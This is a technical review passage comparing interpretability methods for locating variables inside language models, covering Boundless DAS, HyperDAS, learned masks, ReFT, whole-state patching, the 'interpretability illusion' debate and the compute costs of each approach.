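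Boundless DAS rotates the entire state, puts the new directions in order and learns a boundary $c$ along that order. Leaving out a factor that marks the lower end of the range, direction $k$ gets the weight

$$m_k = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{c - k}{\beta}\right)$$

The sigmoid is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the boundary is at 20. With $\beta = 10$, direction 15 has a weight of 0.62 and direction 25 a weight of 0.38, so both contribute and gradient descent can shift the boundary. $\beta$ shrinks during training. At $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the method rounds them to 1 and 0 for the final evaluation.

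Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions. The model had to answer "yes" if an amount of money lay between two bounds, and it was correct 85 percent of the time. Under two of their hypotheses, the model compares the amount with the lower bound or with both bounds. IIA for these hypotheses reached or exceeded 0.85 at the best sites. Two other hypotheses, one of which had the model compute the midpoint of the range, peaked at about 0.72. That is only about 0.12 above the score for random directions, which is high because an intervention that does nothing is still right whenever the predicted answer equals the original one.

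Wu and colleagues still chose the layers by hand. They trained at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so they could locate a variable only to within a few layers.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to select the token positions, but the researcher still chooses the layer where the replacement happens. The second network receives a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and can read the states of both runs at all layers. It outputs a set of directions and a weight for every pairing of a base token with a source token. For example, if the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", it should pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and the patched model should then answer "France".

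Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS at every second layer of Llama3-8B and examined three layers closely, using prompts about cities. In the source prompt it consistently chose tokens of the city's name, at all three layers. Its choices in the base prompt varied with depth:

- At layer 7 they were erratic. They included the marker that opens the text and tokens such as the "is" after the name. Tokens outside the paper's named categories made up 36 percent of the choices.
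- At layer 15 it consistently chose the city's name. Performance also peaked at about this layer.
- At layer 29 it often chose punctuation in prompts written in the data format JSON. Tokens outside the named categories made up 29 percent.

Sun and colleagues remark that nobody had known such punctuation to store facts about cities. A simpler reason for the choice may be that HyperDAS has to pick from a restricted set of positions, whether or not any of them is good. During training, it cannot see or select any base token from the name of the requested attribute onwards, and by layer 29 the model has probably moved the relevant fact towards the end of the prompt, where HyperDAS cannot intervene.

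The restriction exists because the second network had learned a shortcut. Half of the task is to leave other attributes unchanged. For example, replacing a city's latitude should not change the country that the model names. When HyperDAS could detect that the prompt asked for the country, it learned to make no change if its instruction was about latitude, so it scored well without separating the two attributes.

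Learned positions caused another problem because the weights can be fractions during training, which lets one token receive a blend of many states, while the final test allows only one-to-one pairings. A training penalty discourages blends. Without it, the network copied the end of the name to most of the base tokens, and the result broke down under one-to-one pairing. When the penalty was too strong, the network blended all the states, scored almost perfectly with fractional weights, and failed entirely once the weights became 0 or 1. A location that gradient descent finds with fractional weights is worth reporting only if the intervention still works after rounding.

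With these precautions, HyperDAS scored 84.7 percent over five kinds of entity, against 76.0 percent for a version of DAS that always intervenes at the last token of the name, each at the best layer between 10 and 15. The score averages how often an intervention changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. For three-token names, HyperDAS mostly read from the last token in the source prompt but wrote to the second-to-last token in the base prompt.

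### Training the location itself

Some methods give every candidate location a number of its own and let gradient descent adjust all these numbers together. The simplest version works inside a single state. A learned mask $\mathbf{m}$ has one weight between 0 and 1 for each number in the state:

$$\mathbf{b} \leftarrow \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{m} \odot (\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{b})$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Training uses the same pairs and predicted answers as DAS, and a temperature that falls from 1.0 to 0.01 pushes the weights to 0 or 1. Unlike DAS, which constructs new features, a mask chooses among existing ones. These can be the state's own numbers, principal components (the directions in which states vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained beforehand to rewrite each state as a combination of a few out of very many features. The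 researcher still has to train a separate mask at each layer.

If the mask instead covers the whole model, a single training run weighs all the layers against each other. *MIB* includes one such method, uniform gradient sampling, when it compares ways to find circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task. The method learns the probability that each connection between components belongs to the circuit. The loss rewards circuits that reproduce the full model's output and penalises each connection they keep.

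The final version of *MIB* measures how far a method's circuits depart from the full model's behaviour, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better and 0 is ideal. On the colour questions in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the trained mask, which searches all layers at once, scored 0.20. A form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five steps between the two runs scored 0.08, and random circuits scored 0.73. On indirect object identification, the trained mask and this form of attribution patching were about equal. For the larger models, the trained mask needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has.

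LoFiT, by Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), selects attention heads to change a model's behaviour. It multiplies the output of every head by learned factors that start close to 1, and a penalty keeps most of them there. It selects the heads whose factors move furthest from 1, then discards the factors and trains a fixed vector to add to each selected head's output. A single training run therefore ranks heads from all layers on a common scale, but the selected heads are scattered across layers. To choose a layer, a researcher would have to count the selected heads in each layer or sum their scores.

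*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024), by Stoehr, Du and colleagues, uses even fewer parameters. It learns a single multiplier for the activation at each site, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse that activation but cannot add a new direction. The training objective favours multipliers that switch the model from one answer to another, have little effect on other outputs and mostly stay at 1. The method treats the sites whose multipliers differ from 1 after training as the places where the behaviour can be controlled. Other methods train a selector that picks a layer for each input.

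*ReFT* starts from the opposite end. Its main method, LoReFT, keeps the DAS formula but needs no source run, because it also learns what to write into the subspace:

$$\Phi(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{R}^{\top}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{c} - \mathbf{R}\mathbf{h})$$

Gradient descent fits $\mathbf{R}$, $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ to improve the model's performance on a task. The best layers here are those that give the best task performance. *ReFT* advises users to start with interventions at all layers, then remove some, depending on how much performance they will give up for a smaller intervention. With four directions and states of 4,096 numbers, each layer adds about 33,000 parameters, so 32 layers add roughly a million.

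The training does not indicate which layers to drop, so the user has to try different sets of layers. In its commonsense experiments, *ReFT* reused settings chosen on school mathematics problems, and LoReFT still outperformed the other fine-tuning methods in the comparison. The chosen layers evidently worked well enough for a second kind of task, although others might have worked better.

### Trained and untrained methods compared

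*MIB* tests DAS, masks and whole-state patching on the same variables. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over all layers, with the best layer's IIA in brackets. The carry variable records whether the model must carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers.

| Method | Letter (Gemma-2-2B) | Position (Gemma-2-2B) | Carry (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on the state's own numbers | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) |
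| Mask on principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole state, nothing learned | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every column, and *MIB* concludes that it is the best method overall. Sparse autoencoders, which take by far the most training, did no better than the state's own numbers. The poor averages for principal components on the colour questions may be due to the small number of examples.

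The figures in brackets matter more for choosing a layer, and in those figures the advantage of DAS depends on the variable. For the letter, copying the whole state at the best layer worked every time, so training could not improve on it. For the position, DAS gained 16 points over whole-state patching. The gain over other trained methods can also be small. On school science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for the position reached 84 percent with DAS, 82 or 83 with masks on the state's individual numbers or on principal components, and 72 with the whole state.

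A high average across layers can make it harder to choose between them. If DAS finds the letter with 95 percent accuracy on average and 97 percent at best, most layers must be close to the maximum, so ranking them is not very informative. One reason the scores are so close is that the benchmark takes the better of two token positions at each layer. The letter can be changed at its own token in early layers and at the end of the prompt in late layers. A researcher who wants to know when the letter reaches the last token has to look at the scores for that position alone. DAS may also score well at some layers by using directions that the model does not normally use.

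The maximum is also uncertain. *MIB* reports the highest of many layer scores, and the test set for the colour questions has only 50 questions, so a gap of a few points is not enough to prefer one layer over another. For the carry, every method did poorly at every layer. *MIB* suggests that the models may store the carry in a form that straight directions cannot capture, or may have no such variable, in which case picking the best layer for it would be meaningless.

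In a 2025 public competition, one team entered two variants of DAS that pass the learned features through a nonlinear function during training. One of the variants also adds a small network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on facts about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. At the best layer, IIA for a city's country rose from 64 percent with DAS to 79 percent with the simpler variant and 78 percent with the other. The gains were at most 3 points on the colour questions, and the simpler variant gained nothing on the carry.

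The report also gives much lower scores for the carry in Gemma-2-2B than the final version of *MIB* does. DAS at the best layer scores 35 percent in the report and 69 percent in *MIB*. The report doesn't explain the difference, so neither number is a safe baseline for that model.

Arad and colleagues warn that curved functions are flexible enough to find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. The trained function would then be computing the variable itself, and could do so at many layers. They ask for further controls before anyone treats the higher scores as evidence of better localisation. The simpler variant did about as well as the one with the additional network, so most of the gain did not require the extra flexibility.

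## Do patching and trained search point to the same layer?

In the *MIB* results, DAS usually scored higher than whole-state patching, although the whole state contains every direction that DAS could pick. Part of this gap is expected, because many *MIB* pairs require one variable to change while another stays fixed, and copying the whole state changes both. But DAS also scores higher on tasks where the patched model only has to give the answer it gives on the source prompt. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, DAS's median score is two to three times that of whole-state patching.

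Tanyel and Ayvaz ask whether the model or the training produces this extra effect. If training adds more of it at some layers than others, DAS and patching can point to different layers.

### How a part can exceed the whole

If the output changes in proportion to the state, as attribution patching assumes, copying the whole state changes it by $\mathbf{g}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between the source and base states and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient of the output measure. Copying only the part along a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one changes it by

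$$\text{effect}(\mathbf{d}) = (\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{d})\,(\mathbf{d}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the direction, and the second is how far the two inputs differ along it. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the effects of the individual directions add up to $\mathbf{g}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together have an effect of the opposite sign.

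Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a state of two numbers. The source input changes only the first number, so $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (1, 0)$, while the output responds equally to both, so $\mathbf{g} = (1, 1)$.

| Part copied | Change to the state | Change to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.92, 0.38) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

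The direction in the second row has the largest effect because copying it raises the second number by 0.354, although that number is the same in both runs. Copying the perpendicular direction lowers the number by the same amount, so copying both together gives 1. The larger effect does not mean that the direction isolates the variable better, since (1, 0), the direction that does isolate it, gives exactly 1.

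If the output responds only to the second number, so that $\mathbf{g} = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state has no effect, because the two inputs differ only in the first number. Yet copying along the diagonal between the two axes changes the state by (0.5, 0.5) and the output by 0.5. A trained search would therefore report an effect at this site even though the model passes nothing through it.

For a single pair, the largest effect relative to that of the whole state depends only on the angle $\theta$ between $\mathbf{g}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$:

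$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The maximum is 1.207 at 45 degrees, as in the example, and 3.4 at 80 degrees. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so gradient descent turns the direction towards this maximum.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and indirect object identification (IOI), in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained DAS with a single direction and expressed its effect as recovery.

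The first comparison was at the last position after the final layer, where whole-state patching must give a recovery of exactly 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) ended with a recovery significantly above 1 in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, and its median recovery was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was about 80 degrees. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect of a single direction to within a few percent.

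They then kept the starting directions and changed only the loss, to penalise any difference from the output shift that the source input produces. The median result was 3 percent away from a recovery of 1, so most of the excess at this site came from the original loss.

DAS may recover more than patching the whole state because it leaves out something that works against the answer, but the change of noun in CausalGym's subject–verb agreement pairs does not explain the excess. These pairs replace "senators" with "minister", for example, which changes the noun as well as its number. On pairs that changed only the number, such as "senators" and "senator", median recovery was 1.20 to 2.14, against 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs.

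DAS does not always achieve higher recovery than patching the whole state. On IOI with twenty different names, no single direction reached a recovery of 1 in any model, because different pairs of names need different directions. With 16 directions, DAS exceeded 1 in every model.

### Where the layer maps differ

For the layers in between, Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 tasks at every second layer of the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The median difference in recovery at those sites was 0.14, too small to hide a large peak. At some sites, however, DAS had many times the effect of whole-state patching. For the verb in one film review, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole-state patching gave a recovery of 0.09, while DAS gave 0.86.

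The clearest disagreement about layers is in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model, on a task about the word "any". After "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught", the next word can be "any". If the sentence starts with "The", the expected word is "some". At each layer, Tanyel and Ayvaz recorded the word at which each method had its largest effect:

| Layers | Whole-state patching | DAS |
|---|---|---|
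| 0–3 | "No" or "The" | "No" or "The" |
| 4 | "that" | "No" or "The" |
| 5–8 | "has" | "No" or "The" |

From layer 9 onward, whole-state patching had its largest effect at the main verb, "caught". CausalGym had already inferred this route from its DAS map, so the two methods agree on how the information travels, but they differ on when it leaves the first word. From layer 6 to layer 8, recovery at that word is 1.1 to 1.4 with DAS and at most 0.06 with whole-state patching. A researcher who used DAS to find the last layer at which the first word matters would place it several layers too deep.

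The excess at this word depends on attention. A learned direction can make later positions attend to a word they would otherwise ignore, which restores a route the model has stopped using. Freezing all later attention weights at their base-run values, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed at least 97 percent of the DAS effect at the first word. Across all maps, freezing removed 58 percent of the excess but only 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patching.

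Changing the objective was less simple at these layers than at the output, because a single site usually passes on only part of the total shift. Training DAS to match the total shift therefore still produced an excess almost everywhere. The excess largely disappeared only when DAS was trained to match the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Because that target comes from patching, DAS trained this way cannot independently check which layer patching selects, but it can still find which direction carries the effect.

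IIA can fail to show these differences. Once whole-state patching gets every pair right, as it did for the letter variable in *MIB*, a stronger push cannot raise the score. DAS also had significantly higher accuracy at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess. At most of the other sites, comparing accuracies would have missed the difference.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Their check has three steps:

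1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site, both alone and as an addition to patching one other phrase at the same layer. Keep whichever is larger, since the model may need both phrases.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is significantly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and not to the site.
3. If the learned effect is above zero but the whole-state effect is not, do not conclude that the model uses the site.

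They also advise repeating the learned patch with frozen attention. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in recovery:

| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "very" in another sentence, layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

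At "sweet", DAS would favour layer 8 over layer 2, while whole-state patching finds little difference between them. In the last row, most of the DAS effect remains when attention is frozen, although the model passes almost nothing through that site. Freezing attention therefore cannot replace the comparison with whole-state patching.

The check can also ease doubts about a published result. An earlier study of sentiment reported that patching a single DAS direction at every position of a layer gave a recovery of 109.8 percent, although copying the whole states must give 100. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the study's code and got 114.7 percent, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4. That interval includes 100, so the published excess may be noise.

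They also found that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. With the positions corrected, the effects of simple methods, such as taking the difference between two class averages, rose to about the level of whole-state patching. DAS, whose loss rewards a larger effect, still had a larger effect than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks.

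Most of the evidence from inside the models comes from those with at most a billion parameters, and none comes from models trained to follow instructions. The check can also miss a site that matters only together with two or more others, so a zero effect from whole-state patching does not prove that the site has no role in the model's computation.

### New words and new sentence patterns

A learned direction can also fail by overfitting its training examples. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compared DAS with patching on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked". In this sentence, "who" stands for the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "who", an object such as "her" has to follow "liked". An intervention should swap these two continuations.

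They built seven constructions of this kind, each with 200 training pairs and two test sets of 50 pairs. The first test set used the same vocabulary as the training pairs, while the second used entirely different words and a different sentence template. They trained each DAS direction on the other constructions and tested it on the one left out, so even the first test set required some generalisation. The score was the average shift in log odds towards the other continuation.

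In Pythia-1B, patching gave a consistent pattern of scores over the layers on both test sets, but DAS did not generalise to the second. The two methods' results also differed on the first test set when Kumon and Yanaka intervened on attention block outputs. DAS scored lower than patching there, mostly in the early and middle layers, which would make the later layers look more important than they do under patching. The results were closer for individual attention heads.

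Kumon and Yanaka conclude that DAS had probably learned features of the training sentences instead of the grammatical dependency, and that trained methods need testing on a different kind of data. Other learning rates and training lengths gave similar results. They also have separate evidence for the sites that patching found. Information about "who" reached the last word at around layer 7, through a few heads in layers 7 and 9. Amplifying three of these heads improved the model's accuracy on several kinds of sentence in another grammar benchmark. They did not run the same test on the sites that DAS favoured, so the improvement supports the patching sites without ruling out the DAS sites.

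Ordinary held-out examples would not have revealed the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz retested the same constructions at the last position after the final layer in all fourteen models. On a split that only avoided sharing strings with the training set, DAS still exceeded whole-state patching in 172 of the 196 cases where they had found a direction that could do so. On a harder test set with new words and a new template, DAS's median recovery fell to 0.45, but DAS still exceeded whole-state patching in 90 of 210 cases.

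### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already raised the worry that a learned patch might create its own effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they describe an "interpretability illusion" that arises when a learned direction combines two unrelated parts: a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly differs between the inputs.

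They illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers, $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second number plus the third. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the source state's gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, the same as for the source input. The output does not depend on the first number, and the second is 0 for every input until the patch changes it, so the patch only appears to have found where the network keeps its input.

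Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They trained a direction to encode which of the two names comes first. Patching along this direction inside a feed-forward block reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching all of that block's hidden activations increased the difference by 8 percent.

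Feed-forward blocks are prone to the illusion because they have more hidden activations than output dimensions, so many directions in their hidden activations don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in nearly every feed-forward block that lies between two components exchanging information. A trained search over such blocks could therefore appear to succeed at layers that play no part in the task. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less vulnerable, and their further experiments confirmed that a direction they had learned there was faithful to the model's computation.

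In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects given that name are real facts about how a network arranges its information, and that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output of the next weights, then checks whether the remainder still works. In the copying network, the obviously correct direction is the third hidden number. Its remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects it.

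This counterexample fails if the remainder is rescaled to length one, because the remainder then moves the output all the way to 5 and the shortfall disappears. According to a footnote in the reply, Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the remainder, but this makes the shortfall larger. With rescaling in this network, the misleading diagonal also passes the test, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. The small network therefore cannot show that the test works.

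The reply's criticism of the experiments is stronger. The feed-forward direction that reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent produced the predicted answer on only 4.2 percent of pairs, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. They also object to a factual recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so that it only had to produce one memorised answer.

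The dispute did not change the choice of layer in the residual stream. Both groups found the order of the names at the last position after layer 8, counting from 0. Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 11 percent just before that layer and about 70 percent after it. Nanda had already patched the same model and found that the information reached the last position at about the same depth. Wu and colleagues also found the right name itself from layer 9 onwards, both with DAS and by copying activations without training.

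Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful reduced the logit difference by 140.7 percent, more than the 123.6 percent from copying the entire state. A direction can be the right one even if its effect is inflated, and Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures only the size of an effect.

### States that the model never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that a patched state, which takes one part from the source run and the rest from the base run, may be unlike any that the model produces on its own. For example, if the model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

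They measured this divergence for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding a state from sparse autoencoder features, and Boundless DAS. All three produced states further from natural states than natural states are from each other.

Divergence is harmless if the later layers ignore the direction in which a state has moved, because the output stays the same. It matters when the unusual state activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues built a small network with two classes, A and B, in which one unit is inactive for both. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states switched the answer to A, but only by activating that unit. A researcher could mistake this result for evidence of how the network recognises class A, but natural A inputs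 use other units.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the same network, the patched state produced answer A in one context and a third answer, C, in another, although the unpatched network would not have chosen C there. Testing a patch on only one kind of prompt can miss such a change.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training to reduce divergence. For each intervention, they averaged natural states that have the variable values the patched state should have, and penalised the patched state's distance from that average. When Alpaca judged whether a price lay between two bounds, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data, they trained a second version using only the penalty on one group of classes and tested it on another. It transferred better than ordinary DAS, and directions with more divergence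 in training tended to transfer worse. This fits Kumon and Yanaka's results, but nobody has yet shown that the penalty corrects the choice of layer in a language model.

Whole-state patching at a single position avoids part of the problem because the copied state occurred in the source run, but its combination with the base run's other positions may still be new to the model. Staying close to natural states does not guarantee that DAS is safe either. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a learned patch never moves a state further than copying the whole state would, yet it can still open a route through attention.

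### What whole-state patching cannot separate

Whatever the metric, patching a whole state cannot show that a model holds one attribute separately from another, because the patch copies both. For example, if copying the state of "Paris" into a prompt about Vienna changes the country the model names, the site carries information about the country, but the copied state also includes the language.

Whole-state patching can tell two variables apart when they reach a token at different layers, as the position and the letter do in the coconut question. When the same state holds both variables, the researcher needs a method such as DAS to change one and leave the other fixed. RAVEL, a benchmark about attributes of cities and other entities, requires changing one attribute without changing the others. Mueller and colleagues report that copying the whole state fails completely on RAVEL's pairs, so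 a sweep of whole-state patches gives no basis for choosing a layer.

Wu and colleagues make a related case for DAS within a layer. At layer 8 of GPT-2, they found that no single attention head carried the order of the two names. The two heads that earlier work had identified as responsible together reached an IIA below 20 percent, and the score kept rising as they added more heads. A method that copies one head at a time would have missed information spread over many heads.

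On pairs that test separate variables, the effect of patching the whole state is no longer a fair upper limit for DAS. Patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful produced the predicted answer on 74.8 percent of pairs, compared with 54.8 percent for patching the whole state. Training may have inflated the direction's effect, or patching the whole state may have carried over information that disturbed the answer. We can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

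A second set of pairs can help if the prompts in each pair differ only in the variable, as in the agreement pairs where only the number of the noun changes. Copying the whole state between such prompts transfers only what depends on that variable, so if DAS scores higher than whole-state copying, the difference comes from the training. The researcher can use these pairs to find the layers where the model passes the variable on, then train DAS at those layers on the original pairs to test whether the variable is separate from the others.

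## What does each method cost, and can patching shorten the training?

A patching sweep needs one partial run of the model for each prompt pair and site, while a trained search needs many because gradient descent goes through the same pairs repeatedly. If a sweep can narrow the candidates to a few layers, the researcher can skip most of the training but may miss the best layer.

### Counting the runs in a sweep

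A patch after layer $l$ changes nothing in the layers up to $l$, so the model has to rerun only the $L-l$ layers above. Patching every layer of an $L$-layer model once therefore takes

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}(L-l) = \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

layer computations. A full forward pass takes $L$ of them, so the sweep costs $(L-1)/2$ forward passes for each pair and token position. That is 15.5 passes for a model with 32 layers and 39.5 for one with 80. Recording the source run and the base run adds two more. On 100 pairs, sweeping one position of a 32-layer model comes to 1,750 passes.

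Patching late positions can take even less compute. After a patch at the last token, the model only has to recompute that position in each remaining layer, because earlier tokens cannot attend to it.

Khemais (2026), in *Cost Accounting for Reactive Computational Graphs*, notes that standard tools rerun the whole forward pass for every patch, and works out how much computation a program could save by recomputing only what the patch affects. If all layers take the same amount of work, the saving approaches a factor of 2 as the model gets deeper. If each layer's work is proportional to its depth, the factor drops to 1.5. If the order is reversed, so that the earliest layers take the most work, it rises to 3.

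Transformer layers are nearly identical, so the speedup for them should be close to 2. Khemais patched every attention head and feed-forward block in two transformers on a GPU and measured speedups of 2.12 with 12 layers and 2.10 with 24. For a small network on an ordinary processor, fixed overheads lower the predicted limit to about 1.79. Attribution patching saves far more time, but its results are approximate.

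### Counting the runs in a training

Training DAS at layer $l$ also leaves the layers below unchanged, so a program can store their outputs and reuse them. Each training step then needs a forward and a backward pass through the layers above $l$.

Training a whole network takes about twice as much compute in the backward pass as in the forward pass, half for the gradients of the states and half for the gradients of the weights. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and skips the second half, so a step takes the compute of about two forward passes instead of three. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to another method that keeps the weights fixed, gives a matching figure, about 67 percent of the compute of full fine-tuning.

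Khemais proves that the factor of 2 from reusing lower layers disappears if every patch requires new gradients for the whole network. This does not affect DAS, because it trains parameters only at layer $l$ and the backward pass can stop there.

Let $V$ be the number of causal variables, $K$ the number of subspace sizes to try, $E$ the number of epochs (passes through the training pairs) and $b$ the cost of a backward pass relative to a forward pass, here about 1. Training at every layer then costs, in forward passes per pair,

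$$C_{\text{train}} = V K E\,(1+b)\,\frac{L-1}{2}, \qquad \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{patch}}} = V K E\,(1+b)$$

The model's depth cancels out of the ratio. $V$ appears only in the training cost because the researcher can use one set of whole-state patches for every variable, comparing the same patched answers with different predictions for each.

For a model with 32 layers, some illustrative values are:

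| Search at one token position | Forward passes per pair |
|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 15.5 |
| DAS, 1 variable, 1 size, 10 epochs | 310 |
| DAS, 2 variables, 10 sizes, 10 epochs | 6,200 |

These numbers are counts of arithmetic operations and do not predict running times. They leave out the two recorded runs, the evaluation on held-out pairs and the computation that keeps the learned directions perpendicular. If the software reruns the lower layers every time, a patch takes 32 layer computations and a training step takes about 47.5 on average, so the last factor in the ratio is about 1.5 instead of 2.

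Several changes can shrink the product. *MIB* reduces the computation in each training run by learning only the $k$ directions it will copy instead of a complete rotation of the state. Boundless DAS learns the subspace size, which removes most of the factor $K$. In a deep model, training at one layer instead of all of them saves the most.

### Patching first, then DAS

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, tested this shortcut on Gemma-2-2B with the multiple-choice colour questions from *MIB*. Their method, PLOT, patches all 26 layers at the last token and compares the effects with those the causal hypothesis predicts.

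PLOT writes each predicted effect as a list of 26 numbers, one per letter. In the coconut example, the list for the position variable has +1 at the new answer, A, −1 at the old answer, C, and 0 elsewhere. For the letter variable, the +1 is at Q instead. PLOT then copies the whole state at each layer and records how much each letter's logit changes. A layer resembles the letter variable if patching it raises Q and lowers C, and the position variable if patching it raises A.

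The 200 pairs in the fitting set are of three kinds, depending on whether the source prompt has the options in a different order, different letters, or both. PLOT averages the lists within each kind, rescales the averages and joins them. This gives each variable $i$ a list $\mathbf{u}_i$ of 78 numbers and each layer $j$ a list $\mathbf{v}_j$ of the same length.

To match the two sets, PLOT gives each variable a fixed amount of weight and distributes it over the layers. If $\Pi_{ij}$ is the weight that goes from variable $i$ to layer $j$, the method looks for the distribution that minimises

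$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, \lVert \mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{v}_j \rVert^2$$

plus a term that keeps the weights from becoming too concentrated. This is an optimal transport problem, the mathematics of moving mass from one set of places to another at the lowest cost.

The standard version of the problem also requires every layer to receive the same total weight. With two variables and 26 layers, each variable's weight must be spread over the equivalent of 13 layers, most of them irrelevant. Under this rule, PLOT chose layer 6 for the position variable in all five repetitions, and patching layer 6 never produced the predicted answer. Chang and colleagues therefore allowed a layer to receive almost no weight. PLOT then chose layer 17 three times and layer 19 twice. Patching produced the predicted answer in about 77 percent of cases at layer 17 and about 69 percent at layer 19.

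PLOT uses the weights only to shortlist layers. For each variable, it takes the six layers with the most weight, patches each on 200 new pairs, and keeps the one with the highest IIA. It can then either divide the state at that layer into smaller pieces and match those in the same way, which requires no training, or train DAS at that layer alone.

The table compares these options with a full DAS search and with learned masks. IIA and running time are averages over the five repetitions. The layers come from the first repetition and are counted from 0.

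| Method | IIA, position | IIA, letter | Mean IIA | Minutes | Layers (position, letter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at all 26 layers | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 | 17, 20 |
| DAS at the layers PLOT chose | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 | 17, 24 |
| PLOT without training, on principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 | 17, 24 |
| Mask on principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 | 17, 23 |
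| Mask on the state's own numbers | 0.788 | 0.661 | 0.725 | 14 | 17, 23 |

Chang and colleagues accept an answer only if the model's top token is exactly the predicted letter. *MIB* uses a looser rule, so these scores are not comparable with the ones reported earlier.

The full search fits 520 subspaces, one for each combination of two variables, 26 layers and ten sizes, at just under a minute each. The guided search fits 20, which at the same rate would take about 20 of its 25 minutes and leave between five and six for choosing the layers and the final test. Choosing the layers could take fewer patched runs. PLOT patches the six shortlisted layers under 16 settings, which can mean over 38,000 runs, while a single sweep of 26 layers on 200 pairs takes 5,200.

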